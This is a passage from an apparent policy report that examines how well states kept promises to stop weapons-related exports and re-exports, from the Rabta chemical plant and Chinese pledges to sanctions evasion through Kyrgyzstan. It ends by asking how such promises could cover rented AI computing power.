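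An earlier check had the same weakness. In July 1985 the embassy in Moscow passed on a tip that Imhausen's "pharmaceutical" project in Hong Kong was really for Libya. The economics ministry asked the licensing office, which found that Imhausen had not applied for any export licences. That would be true whether the firm was innocent or evading the controls. The BND had no information of its own and thought the technical grounds for suspicion were mistaken. The chronology lists no further inquiry into the tip.

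Some Americans concluded that the West German government had deliberately ignored the evidence. Senator Jesse Helms, in a speech printed as *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (1989), counted 24 BND reports on Libyan chemical weapons activity before the scandal broke, and argued that officials knew their superiors did not want to hear accusations against exporters. He overstated the early evidence. He cited a BND report of April 1980 about help from West German experts, but omitted the agency's view that the plant might be an ordinary chemical factory and that German firms were not knowingly involved. He also dated the Moscow tip a year too early. His best evidence is the American note of May 1988, which officials did not bring to Genscher's attention until 16 January 1989. The delay shows that they gave the warning little priority, though it doesn't prove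 that anyone had told them to.

Kohl did suffer politically. The opposition accused him of deceiving the public, and newspapers that had repeated his denials turned on him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Libya Plant Poisons U.S.-Bonn Ties*. The affair was much more damaging at home than an ordinary export offence would have been, because it raised the prospect of Germans helping to make poison gas that might be used against Israel. Few export-control promises get this much public attention at home.

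In June 1990 a court in Mannheim sentenced Hippenstiel-Imhausen to five years in prison for violating export laws and evading tax (*W. German Guilty in Libyan Plant Case*, Los Angeles Times, 1990). Prosecutors could not charge him with anything more serious.

Changing the law took longer than the trial, and Badelt called the process a history of delay and dilution. The cabinet agreed on tougher rules within days of the scandal, and President-elect Bush publicly defended Kohl's good faith. Industry then objected, and members of the governing parties tried to drop the offence of "reckless" assistance to weapons programmes and to halve the minimum sentence from two years to one. In May 1990, several American senators wrote to the president of the West German parliament to urge a quick vote. The upper house forced the government to restore the two-year minimum, and the law took effect on 11 November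 1990, 22 months after Kohl's first public promise.

The final reforms were still substantial. By early 1992 the government could require a licence for any product if the exporter knew it was for weapons production, and courts could jail Germans who helped make chemical weapons abroad. The licensing office had increased its export-control staff from about 70 to 228, and customs officers audited 1,051 exporters in a year, up from 405 in 1989, according to the Bundesregierung (1992). The reforms gave Genscher's undertaking the legal backing and staff it had lacked, but they came too late to stop the Rabta plant. In March 1990 American officials said the plant had begun production, and West German intelligence agreed that Libya had made about 30 tonnes of mustard gas.

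### China's three promises

China had declared since 1984 that it would require safeguards on its nuclear exports. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In 1995 a Chinese state-owned company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, which support the spinning rotors of uranium centrifuges. The magnets went to a nuclear weapons laboratory that was not under safeguards. The Washington Times made the sale public in February 1996 by publishing a CIA finding. Its article, reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan* (1996), predicted that Congress would press harder for the sanctions that American law required.

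The Clinton administration decided that sanctions were not warranted, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Kan, 1996). The State Department said it had no evidence that the Chinese government had wilfully helped Pakistan's weapons programme. The next day, 11 May 1996, China's foreign ministry declared that China would not assist unsafeguarded nuclear facilities.

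The promise seems to have held for the most part. No sale on the scale of the ring magnets has come to light since, although the press reported a few months later that China had sold an industrial furnace and diagnostic equipment to an unsafeguarded Pakistani site (Kan 2002, *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*). The State Department said it had not concluded that China had broken the promise, but did not say whether the equipment had arrived before or after China made it. The CIA later told Congress that it could not rule out continuing contacts between Chinese companies and Pakistan's weapons programme. The promise left China free to build power reactors for Pakistan at Chashma, because those were under safeguards.

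China made its second promise in October 1997, before a summit between Presidents Jiang Zemin and Clinton. It assured the United States in writing that it would finish two small projects in Iran, a research reactor and a factory for zirconium (a metal that encases reactor fuel), and would then begin no new nuclear cooperation there. In return it wanted access to American reactor technology. The two countries had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but Congress had barred its use until the president certified that China was not helping other states acquire nuclear weapons. Clinton certified this in January 1998.

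China's nuclear promise on Iran is the clearest example of a pledge that a government largely kept. China gave up plans to build Iran a uranium conversion plant at Isfahan, and the CIA later judged that the Chinese appeared to have lived up to their commitments, though it knew of some contacts that raised questions. The promise was easy to monitor, since a reactor or conversion plant takes years to build and only a few state-owned companies could supply one. The reward was also large, and the United States could withdraw it. But China may have given up little, because its plan to sell Iran two power reactors had already stalled. The promise also did not stop Iran from obtaining a conversion plant, because Iran already had the Chinese design and built the plant itself.

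The third promise was much harder to enforce. On 21 November 2000 the foreign ministry declared that China had no intention of assisting any country "in any way" to develop ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons. By this it meant missiles that could carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. It also promised to publish export rules and a list of controlled items. The United States agreed to waive sanctions for past Chinese missile sales to Pakistan and Iran and to resume work on allowing Chinese rockets to launch American satellites.

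There is no public evidence that China has since sold complete missiles of this kind to Pakistan or Iran, but sales of parts and materials continued. In September 2001 the United States sanctioned a Chinese company for supplying missile components to Pakistan. China published its missile export rules in August 2002, 21 months after promising them. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2006) still described Chinese proliferation as a long-standing concern in Congress.

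The best-documented allegations concern Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman also known as Karl Lee. The United States sanctioned his company LIMMT in 2006, and in 2014 prosecutors in New York charged him with evading those sanctions. According to the complaint (Iran Watch, *Verified Complaint and Superseding Indictment Against Li Fangwei*, 2014), his companies did extensive business with Iran, including sales of metallurgical goods that the United Nations had banned. RFE/RL reported that the Justice Department accused him of "subterfuge and deceit" and that the government seized almost $7 million from his front companies. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman rejected the charges and said China opposed the United States using its domestic law to punish Chinese companies and individuals.

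In 2023 prosecutors charged an associate of Li's, Xiangjiang Qiao, over a scheme that allegedly ran from March 2019 to September 2022 and involved a type of graphite used in missiles. Qiao worked for Sinotech Dalian, which the Justice Department described as part of Li's network. In *Karl Lee's Network Lives On*, Iran Watch argues that the case is evidence that the network remained active. The indictment, in Iran Watch's *United States of America v. Xiangjiang Qiao* (2023), refers to a "purported" Iranian customer, so it doesn't establish that any of the graphite reached Iran. Neither man has stood trial on the allegations against him.

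The Chinese government may have missed Li's early sales because metals and graphite have many civilian uses and a renamed trading company is harder to detect than a state nuclear corporation's reactor. But the American sanctions publicly identified his company in 2006. After that, either the government did not want to stop him or it did not consider the matter important enough to act effectively.

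### Russian assurances about Iran's missiles

In 1995 Russia joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among supplier states to restrict exports of longer-range missiles and their technology. By early 1997 American and Israeli intelligence agencies believed that Russian institutes were helping Iran to develop the Shahab-3, a missile with a range of about 1,300 kilometres. Vice-President Al Gore raised the matter with the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin. President Boris Yeltsin's government repeatedly assured the United States that helping Iran to build such missiles was not Russian policy, and blamed any assistance on firms or individuals acting without permission.

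That assurance covered only government policy. The Russian government could have a policy against helping Iran and still do little when an underfunded institute sold training, materials or engineers' time. But many of the suspected suppliers were state institutes and universities, so Russian ministers had more power over them than the West German government had over a family firm.

The United States pressed Russia through joint investigations, the prospect of more commercial satellite launches, and the threat of sanctions, and Russia took some action in response. In November 1997 its security service expelled an Iranian whom it accused of trying to buy missile designs. In January 1998 a decree allowed the government to control unlisted goods and services that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction or missiles. In July the government announced that it was investigating nine organisations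 for possible export violations. Iran still tested the Shahab-3 a week later, on 22 July. The United States imposed sanctions on seven of the nine organisations that month and on three more Russian institutions in January 1999.

Russia adopted a full export-control law in July 1999, but the CIA continued to tell Congress that Russian organisations were supplying Iran with missile-related goods and know-how. Denials of state involvement may have been accurate in some cases, but they were a poor guide to whether Iran would get the help. Outsiders still cannot tell how much of the trade senior officials approved, how much they tolerated and how much they failed to notice.

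The Clinton administration also had reasons to give the assurances time to work. It wanted Russian cooperation on arms control and the International Space Station. In June 1998 the president vetoed a bill that would have required sanctions on foreign organisations that helped Iran's missile programme. The administration argued that automatic penalties would undermine the cooperation it was getting. In 2000 Congress passed a milder law that required regular reports on suspected suppliers and let the president decide whether to punish them.

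### Malaysia and the centrifuge parts

In October 2003 officials intercepted a ship bound for Libya and seized five containers of centrifuge parts. The boxes carried the name of Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a Malaysian firm, according to Malaysiakini's *Secretive Swiss consultant kept Scope in the dark*. The parts were for a secret uranium-enrichment programme Libya was building with help from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan. Fox News, citing the police inquiry that followed, reported that SCOPE had made more than 25,000 such parts for a company in Dubai.

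Malaysia had made no specific promise about centrifuge parts, but as a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty it had a general duty not to supply such equipment for use without safeguards. Its government vouched for the firm only after the seizure. CIA and MI6 officers met the head of Malaysia's Special Branch, the police intelligence service, on 10 November 2003, according to the Malaysian police's *Malaysia Police Report into AQ Khan network* (2004). When the story became public, the prime minister, Abdullah Badawi, called the parts "generic" and said they had many non-nuclear uses. He also ordered the police to investigate "without fear or favour", with help from the IAEA, Dawn reported.

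Abdullah's son was the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company, so the public had good reason to doubt an inquiry by Abdullah's government. In February 2004 the police cleared the firm, concluding that B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman who had helped arrange the order, knew what the parts were for and that SCOPE did not. This is plausible, because the factory manager said the customer had described the parts as equipment for the oil and gas industry, and a machine shop might not recognise a centrifuge from separate components.

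Even if the police were right, their finding did little to help the government prevent another shipment. The factory manager also said that the parts had required no special export permit. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on exports of civilian goods that could help make weapons, so officials had no routine reason to ask who the final customer was. In May 2004 they detained Tahir under the Internal Security Act, which allowed them to hold him indefinitely without trial, according to Dawn. His detention removed one middleman but gave customs officers no new power over exports.

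Malaysia took another six years to produce the necessary law. It announced the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, just before President Obama's Nuclear Security Summit in Washington. Lieggi, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, called it a positive step by a country that critics had long accused of neglecting export controls. The timing suggests that the government wanted credit from the United States, although a UN Security Council resolution had required every state to adopt such controls since 2004.

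Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Act 2010* (Parliament of Malaysia, 2010) requires permits for exporting, transshipping and transiting listed goods, regulates brokers who arrange such deals, and lets officials control unlisted goods if they suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction. Customs officers, police, the maritime enforcement agency and the communications regulator can enforce it. If the Act had existed in 2002, officials would at least have had grounds to ask questions about SCOPE's order. It is less certain that they would have asked, because the parts looked ordinary and the declared buyer was in Dubai.

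### Where the promises failed

For each case, the table lists answers to the five questions about willingness, law, sight, duration and the recipient's attitude. Several answers, especially those about what a government wanted, are judgements based on incomplete evidence.

| Case | Was the host willing? | Did its law reach the conduct? | Could it see the conduct? | Did the promise last? | Did the US want the truth? |
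|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, chemical weapons | Weakly, until the scandal | No; know-how and work abroad were legal | Partly | Yes, through the 1990 law | Yes |
| China 1996, unsafeguarded sites | Mostly | Yes; the state owned the main suppliers | Yes | Largely | Partly; it preferred to avoid sanctions |
| China 1997, nuclear projects in Iran | Yes, for a large reward | Yes, for the same reason | Yes; the projects were few and large | Largely | Partly; it wanted to sell reactors |
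| China 2000, missiles | Doubtful for parts and materials | Only fully from 2002 | Yes in Li's case, at least from 2006 | Not for parts and materials | Yes, though it also wanted a deal |
| Russia, missiles | Divided | Partly, from 1998 | Probably, at state institutes | No | Partly; it wanted help on other matters |
| Malaysia, centrifuge parts | Unclear | No | No | No specific promise to test | Yes |

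Gaps in the law explain much of what happened in West Germany and Malaysia. In both countries, officials investigated a firm that had supplied a weapons programme, found no offence and treated that as if it settled the foreign complaint. An exporting state that is told no law was broken should therefore check what the host state's law forbids.

In Russia and China, suspected sales continued after new laws gave the government the power to stop them. This supports the argument by Downs and colleagues that a promise needs enforcement when breaking it is profitable. West Germany's experience gives more support to Chayes and Chayes, who stressed lack of capacity as a reason states break their promises. Its government added staff, audits and criminal penalties once it accepted that it had a problem. But it accepted this only after an ally had embarrassed it in public, so the effects of capacity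 and pressure are hard to separate.

The host governments' own export checks exposed none of these cases. American intelligence agencies, or reporters who learned what they had found, exposed almost all of them. The West German chronology is unusually candid about what officials had known, but the government published it because parliament demanded it after the scandal. When a host government reports no diversion, this is therefore little evidence that none occurred, unless foreign intelligence services are also looking for it.

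American officials did not always want to act on what they learned. Earlier administrations had certified that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device so that aid could continue, and the Clinton administration had large commercial and diplomatic interests in accepting China's promises. Accepting the 1996 promise instead of imposing sanctions may still have been sensible, since China seems mostly to have kept it. Doing the same with the 2000 promise worked less well.

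A few state-owned corporations controlled China's nuclear exports, whereas any metals trader could sell materials for missiles. AI chip importers, data-centre operators and cloud firms are mostly private and can be set up quickly, so a promise about them is more like China's missile promise than its nuclear one.

Host states were also slow to give their promises legal force. After the first public scandal, foreign complaint or promise, China took 21 months to publish missile export rules, West Germany took 22 months to change its law, Russia took about two and a half years to pass a full statute, and Malaysia took six and a half years. Libya had mustard gas and Iran had tested a missile before the relevant laws were complete. An exporting state can avoid this delay by asking for the law before it ships the goods.

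## Did transit countries keep their promises to stop re-exports?

In 2007, the United States threatened the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with tighter licensing, and the UAE responded by passing an export-control law. The UAE made few of the goods that worried American officials. Traders in Dubai bought them abroad and resold them, often to Iran. Transit countries like the UAE resemble chip hubs more closely than West Germany or China do, because the goods arrive lawfully from elsewhere and the government's promise concerns where they go next.

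Transit countries have mostly done a poor job of keeping such promises. Their governments tended to act after somebody threatened their trade, banks or reputation, and the goods often took another route.

### The UAE's export law and the trade with Iran

On 26 February 2007, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invited comments on *Country Group C*, a proposal for a new category of countries called "Destinations of Diversion Concern". According to Export Law Blog, a site on American trade law, BIS would consider how many goods passed through a country and whether its controls on exports and re-exports were inadequate. Licensing policy for the listed countries would "likely change".

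The UAE avoided the list because it had drafted an export control law. Export Law Blog quotes a press report that Christopher Padilla, the American assistant secretary for export administration, had told other officials that the list would not include the UAE. He made that decision after talks in Washington with the Emirati economy minister and after the Emirati cabinet approved the draft law.

The draft was weak evidence that the UAE would comply in the future, since a government that only wanted to stay off the list would also have produced one. The United States withdrew its threat before it could see whether the UAE would enforce anything.

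The UAE did enact the law, Federal Law No. 13 of 2007, at the end of August. But in June the Bureau of Industry and Security (2007) had already proposed to impose licence requirements on individual foreign companies instead of "entire destinations", a change it said would disrupt legitimate trade less. It adopted that proposal in 2008 and left Country Group C empty. This moved the penalty from the host government to the trading firms, which were profiting from diversion. But it also meant that the UAE as a whole no longer stood to lose anything by enforcing its new law weakly.

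By mid-2010 the Emirati authorities had closed about 40 local and foreign firms that they suspected of supplying dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Iran and other buyers. It is hard to know how much this helped, because the owner of a small trading company can open another one. American rather than Emirati prosecutors brought the best-known case of the period, charging eight people and eight companies in September 2008 over American electronics that had gone to Iran, much of it through Dubai. That scheme began before the law existed, so the case is a poor test of the law. A senator's complaint in the Congressional Record (2008) that dual-use technology had reached Iran through Britain and the UAE is probably a poor test for the same reason.

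This evidence does not show how much of the trade stopped. The US government still gives weight to the UAE's assurances, though. When BIS eased export controls on the UAE in 2026, it cited the country's commitment to preventing diversion, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026).

### Swiss grenades in Syria

Switzerland had a much more specific promise from the UAE. In 2003 the Swiss arms maker RUAG shipped 225,162 hand grenades to the Emirati armed forces, which signed a declaration, at director level, that they would not re-export them. In July 2012 the press published a photograph of one of the grenades in Syria. The figures come from *Federal Council acknowledges inquiries concerning Swiss hand grenades allegedly used in Syria*, a statement by the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), which licenses Swiss arms exports.

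The Swiss Federal Council's *Swiss hand grenades in Syria* reported that September that the Emirates had given grenades to Jordan, and that they had evidently reached Syria from there. The Emirates' promise did not explicitly prohibit gifts or loans, which Swiss declarations have done only since 2006. An Emirati officer might have thought the older text covered only sales, although sending grenades to Jordan is a re-export on any ordinary reading.

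The UAE then gave Switzerland a second written assurance, saying that it had re-exported no other Swiss war materiel. This is hard to reconcile with a 2005 inquiry, recalled in TagesWoche's *Swiss toughen up demands on arms buyers*, into Swiss-built armoured vehicles that had gone from the UAE to Morocco. The Emirati government may have meant only that there were no cases beyond those Switzerland already knew of. Switzerland had suspended arms exports to the UAE in July 2012, but soon lifted the ban. It had also suspended exports to Qatar after Qatar's Swiss munitions turned up in Libya in 2011. It lifted that ban after five months, when an investigation blamed a "military logistics error".

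The more lasting response was a change to the Swiss Federal Council's *Ordinance of 25 February 1998 on War Material* (1998), which since 1 November 2012 has let the licensing authority reserve a right to inspect weapons in the buyer's country if there is an increased risk that the buyer will pass them on. For large exports, the destination country must also promise in a diplomatic note not to re-export the weapons, so a director in the armed forces could no longer give that promise alone.

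Switzerland carried out 65 of these checks in 40 countries between 2012 and the end of 2024, or about five a year, according to SECO's *Exportations de matériel de guerre en 2024* (2025). In 2024 inspectors visited six countries, while Swiss firms exported war materiel to 60. Inspectors visited the UAE in 2019, according to an earlier SECO report.

SECO's annual figures do not say how many checks uncovered a breach, so no failure rate is available. Several individual results have become public, some of them only because journalists asked for the inspectors' reports:

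| Country | What happened | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | Inspectors could verify 9 of 40 rifles and sub-machine guns | 31 weapons unaccounted for; Switzerland halted exports |
| Jordan, February 2025 | Officials refused access to certain weapons, and there was "no trace" of others | A broken promise to allow inspection; possibly diversion |
| India | Officials showed inspectors the weapons mainly by video | Little about where the weapons were |

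Swissinfo reported that the Swiss authorities did not know whether Lebanon had passed on the missing guns or simply refused to show them. Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors* describes a similar uncertainty. The Swiss Times' *India shows Swiss inspectors weapons mainly by video* doesn't report any missing weapons. The checks therefore proved few breaches but produced much useful evidence, since an army that has kept its promise should be able to show inspectors 40 guns on request. Breaches also occur in places an exporter would consider safe. Swissinfo reported that SECO blacklisted a Polish buyer of Swiss ammunition for breaking its re-export undertaking.

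The Swiss Federal Audit Office thought the checks abroad had limited success, according to Swissinfo's *Uncensored report on arms exports reveals shortcomings*. It wanted SECO to put more of its effort into auditing Swiss manufacturers, whose premises SECO may enter at any time. Those audits would catch a manufacturer that lied about its customer, but they would not have caught the re-export of the grenades, because RUAG sold them to the buyer it had declared.

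On 29 November 2026, 54.3% of Swiss voters backed a law that scales back these promises. Switzerland will require a no-re-export declaration only where foreign policy, neutrality or security demands it. According to cash.ch's *Stimmbevölkerung öffnet Türen für gelockerte Waffenexporte*, the looser rules apply to 36 countries, including EU members and the United States but not Saudi Arabia. Inspectors will have nothing to verify where there is no declaration. The main motives were jobs and security of supply after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, since European buyers disliked Swiss vetoes over weapons they had bought.

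### Promises not to help Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the United States and their allies banned a wide range of exports to Russia. Turkey, the UAE, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan did not join them, and Western envoys asked them for a narrower commitment. The EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, told reporters in the Kyrgyz capital, Bishkek, that the EU was not asking Kyrgyzstan to adopt its sanctions, only to stop others from using its territory to evade them (24.KG's *EU Sanctions Envoy in Bishkek*).

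The governments' replies ranged from specific measures to general statements. Turkey stopped the transit of sanctioned goods to Russia in March 2023. Kazakhstan began tracking shipments electronically that spring. An Emirati official said the UAE was monitoring exports of dual-use goods. Kyrgyz leaders denied that their country was a significant route and later said they would act against firms that supplied Russia.

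Turkey's total exports to Russia rose in 2023 despite the transit ban. The best-known fall in trade came after December 2023, when the United States said it might sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Turkish banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments, and Turkish exports to Russia fell by roughly a third in the first quarter of 2024. Those totals include food and clothing as well as electronics, so they are only a rough guide to trade in military goods. Still, the banks' fear of losing access to dollars seems to have reduced trade more than the government's pledge had.

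Western governments use a shared list of about 50 "common high-priority" product types that matter on the battlefield, such as chips, radio equipment and machine tools. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) found that the EU had largely stopped direct exports of the goods that Russia's military needs most, but that circumvention remained a problem. In a sample of high-priority goods, EU trade with Turkey, Armenia and Kazakhstan rose sharply after the invasion, and so did those countries' trade with Russia and Belarus.

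The routes then changed. According to Diário de Notícias' *Sanções da Europa à Rússia são eficazes, mas russos contornam parte*, the auditors described heavy redirection through Turkey, Armenia and Kazakhstan in the first years of the war, and later through new hubs, notably in Southeast Asia. China's total trade with Russia was 82% higher in 2024 than in 2021. A transit country could therefore keep its promise without much reducing what Russia received, although longer routes raised Russia's costs.

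Kazakhstan has the best reputation of the group. O'Sullivan credited it with significant measures against the transit of military goods. But The Insider's *EU bans sale of CNC machines to Kyrgyzstan* reports that a company registered in Latvia exported $1.3 million of Western industrial automation equipment to Russia in 2024, and that documents showed the shipments went through Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan.

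Kyrgyzstan has the worst figures. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/508* (2026), its imports of high-priority goods from the EU in the first ten months of 2025 were almost 800% higher than before the war, and its exports of such goods to Russia were 1,200% higher. This was more than three years after the invasion and after repeated talks with the EU.

Kyrgyzstan is an especially attractive route for evading sanctions because it belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union, a Russian-led trade bloc, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU imposes "anti-circumvention" sanctions on Kyrgyzstan for assisting Russia*.

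### What trade statistics can and cannot show

An 800% rise may start from almost nothing. If a country bought $1 million of machine tools annually before the war, two more large orders could multiply the total several times. O'Sullivan said that the goods were a tiny share of Kyrgyzstan's trade, but that even small volumes of cheap components can go into drones and missiles. Percentages help to spot unusual changes, but estimating how many missiles Russia can build requires quantities.

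Rising exports on both legs of a route also don't prove that the same goods made both trips. Some growth in EU exports to Kyrgyzstan could be innocent. Before 2022, a Kyrgyz factory might have bought a German machine from a distributor in Moscow, and customs officers would have recorded an export to Russia. The same purchase would now be recorded as an export to Kyrgyzstan. The case for diversion is much stronger when a country neither makes the goods nor has a use for them, as O'Sullivan said of the machine tools and radios.

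The main problem is that EU export figures record the destination an exporter declares. A lorry with papers for Bishkek can unload in Russia on the way, and the figures will still show an export to Kyrgyzstan. Kyrgyzstan and Russia also both belong to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union, so there is no ordinary customs border between them and the records of their trade are weaker. The table shows what would appear in the statistics if a European company's machine took each of five routes, assuming everyone fills in the records as usual.

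| What happens to the machine | EU exports to Kyrgyzstan | Kyrgyz imports from the EU | Kyrgyz exports to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Kyrgyz factory keeps it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Kyrgyz trader openly re-exports it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A Kyrgyz trader sends it to Russia without declaring it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The driver unloads it in Russia on the way | Yes | No | No |
| The company's factory in a third country ships it to Russia | No | No | No |

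An official who sees only trade statistics cannot tell honest use from undeclared re-export. If goods bound for Kyrgyzstan are unloaded in Russia instead, recorded EU exports to Kyrgyzstan exceed recorded Kyrgyz imports from the EU. Analysts look for such gaps by comparing both sides' records of the same trade, but gaps can also come from late reporting, different valuations or a different product code at the second border.

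The route through Russia matters when judging Kyrgyzstan's promise, because goods diverted in Russia never reach Kyrgyz customs. Kyrgyzstan could inspect every lorry that arrived and still appear in EU figures as a major destination. Preventing this diversion is up to the exporting side, and the EU has banned the transit of many listed goods through Russia. The April 2026 decision extended that list.

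The comparison does not cover goods produced in third countries. Research by the Kyiv School of Economics found that subsidiaries of Western companies had originally produced 44% of the goods that Russia imported from countries without sanctions, according to The Brussels Times' *Too late, too narrow*. Those goods may never have been in the EU, so a government's promise to stop only re-exports may not cover them.

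A fall in recorded trade, like a rise, needs careful interpretation, because the trade may have stopped, moved to a new hub or continued under a different product code. Trade values can also mislead in either direction. If Russian buyers pay twice as much for half as many chips, the total value does not change. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, which removed the simplest way to check what arrived. The auditors did not try to estimate how much trade would have disappeared if everyone had fully enforced the sanctions.

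Weapons wreckage provides a partial check on trade statistics. Investigators still find EU-made parts in recently manufactured Russian missiles and drones, which proves that some got through, regardless of the statistics. They can't check for diverted AI chips this way, because the chips stay inside data centres. Customs codes are little help either, because servers with AI chips can share a code with ordinary computers.

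### When the EU acted against a country

In June 2023 the EU gave itself the power to ban exports of particular goods to a whole country helping Russia evade sanctions, without having to prove that anyone intended to break the rules. It called this a "last resort measure", according to the Atlantic Council's *EU targets Kyrgyzstan as Brussels seeks to prevent Russian sanctions evasion*.

It first used the power on 23 April 2026, against Kyrgyzstan, which remains the only country known to have faced it. The ban covers two product codes. One is for metal-machining centres, which can make precise parts for weapons, and the other is for equipment that transmits voice and data, which can carry signals from drones.

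The EU took 34 months to reach that point, and Kyrgyzstan's conduct explains only part of the delay. The draft measure stated that the Kyrgyz authorities had not put "effective" controls in place despite repeated talks, according to RFE/RL's *Kyrgyzstan May Be First State Targeted Under EU Anti‑Circumvention Rules*. But all 27 member states had to agree, and European governments had an interest in not acting on what their own trade data showed. RFE/RL's diplomatic sources thought that Germany, a large supplier of the machines, might object. bne IntelliNews reported that Hungary's government blocked the whole sanctions package until it lost an election in mid-April.

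O'Sullivan said that the EU bases its decisions on trade flows and does not favour one country over another. Yet the auditors found parallel rises in high-priority trade through Turkey, Armenia and Kazakhstan, and the EU is not known to have used the power against any of the three. There are good reasons to treat Turkey differently, since it had taken some measures and a ban on such a large trading partner would hurt much more legitimate trade. But Kyrgyzstan also has far less power to retaliate. Other governments could reasonably conclude that breaking a promise to the EU is safer if their market is large.

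The threat had some effect on what Kyrgyz officials said. Daniyar Amangeldiev, the first deputy head of the cabinet, worried about "consequences for our image". After the press reported that Kyrgyzstan might sue the EU, he told The Insider that this was a misunderstanding and that the authorities were ready to act against companies supplying Russia with sanctioned goods. The Kremlin's spokesman, however, defended the re-exports as Kyrgyzstan pursuing its own national interests.

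It is too early to know whether the ban has reduced the flow. Campaigners consider it too narrow because traders can switch to high-priority goods that remain legal. Freedom for Eurasia has asked the EU to extend it to all such goods (*SCAP and FFE call on the EU to ban exports*, 2026). The EU has also continued to list individual firms. Its next package, in July, added 27 companies outside Russia, including 14 in China, four in Turkey, three in Kyrgyzstan and two each in Kazakhstan and the UAE (*EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia*).

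Penalties on individual firms, unlike a country-wide ban, give a trader who wants to sell in Europe again a reason to stop the activity that was penalised. The Council of the European Union had cut five organisations off from business with the EU for keeping money flowing to Russia, and in the April decision it lifted those restrictions because the organisations had closed the loopholes and ended the activity. A Kyrgyz workshop that needs a machining centre for its own use cannot get one from the EU by behaving well, and has to hope that its government will persuade the EU to lift the ban.

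## What can a host state promise when computing power is rented, not shipped?

A transit country that promises to stop re-exports can have its customs officers inspect lorries and containers, but there is no shipment to inspect when a foreign laboratory rents computing power. The chips stay in a data centre, and the laboratory's engineers send training data to them over the internet and download the finished model. Even a very large model fits on a few ordinary hard drives, and encrypted traffic carrying it looks much like any other encrypted traffic.

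A host government that promises to keep a barred laboratory from using rented chips is making a promise about private contracts. These contracts are usually confidential, officials have no routine reason to see them, and the laboratory's name may not appear in them.

### Who can see what in a cloud chain

Several companies usually stand between the chip maker and the person using the chip. A chip maker such as Nvidia supplies a server manufacturer, which sells servers to a cloud operator. The operator may keep them in its own building or use colocation, where a data centre provides space and power for servers that a tenant owns and runs. The operator's customer may use the computing power itself, resell it, or train a model for someone else. The table shows what each party normally knows.

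| Party | Usually knows | Usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Who first bought the chips, and their serial numbers | Who rents them years later |
| Server seller | The buyer, the delivery address and the buyer's stated plans | Which customers the buyer signs up afterwards |
| Building owner, in colocation | The tenant, its racks and its power use | The tenant's customers and what the servers are computing |
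| Cloud operator | Who pays, how many chips they use and for how long | The content of the work, and whom a reseller serves |
| Reseller or contractor | Its own client | Who is behind that client, if the client hides it |
| Final user | What the work is and who will benefit | Little that matters, but it has the most reason to keep quiet |
| Host government | Import records, company registrations and large power connections | Rental contracts and their users, unless a law makes firms report them |

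The cloud operator has the best chance of noticing a barred user. It can often recognise a large training run, because thousands of chips work together at close to full power for weeks. But the pattern looks the same whether the model is for a Japanese laboratory or a Chinese one. If a customer rents whole servers and installs its own software, the operator normally cannot inspect the work without breaking the contract.

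The customer on the contract may also not be the company that benefits from the computing. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to find out who ultimately benefits, and whether an intermediary is training models for a restricted firm.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory hires an engineering firm in Singapore to train a model. The engineering firm rents servers from a Malaysian cloud operator, which keeps them in a property company's building. If the Malaysian trade ministry inquires, the property company will truthfully say that its tenant is Malaysian, and the operator will truthfully say that its customer is Singaporean. Only the engineering firm could name the laboratory, and it is in Singapore.

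True answers also go out of date quickly. An operator can switch a rented server from one customer to another in minutes, whereas diverting a shipped server requires finding a buyer, forging papers and moving a heavy machine. An official who checks the customer list in March therefore learns little about who is using the server in June.

### Why renting seemed lawful until November 2026

BIS first advised in January 2009 that renting out computing capacity falls outside the export rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Similarly, BIS held that a company that let foreigners use a program on an American server was not exporting the program, as long as they could not download it or receive its code.

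The first chip controls did not clearly change this. In October 2023 BIS published a rule requiring a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. The rule did not expressly specify whether chips were "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on them, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips therefore appeared free to rent them. As demand fell in China, it rose in neighbouring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips.

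Those rankings are a poor measure of how much computing power Chinese firms use abroad. Customs officers record when chips arrive but don't record who later logs in to use them. American and local companies have also built data centres in these countries.

One limit did apply to renting. In May 2025 BIS warned that a seller might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would train a model for a Chinese company, for use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Sellers would rarely know who a data centre's customers were and what their models were for.

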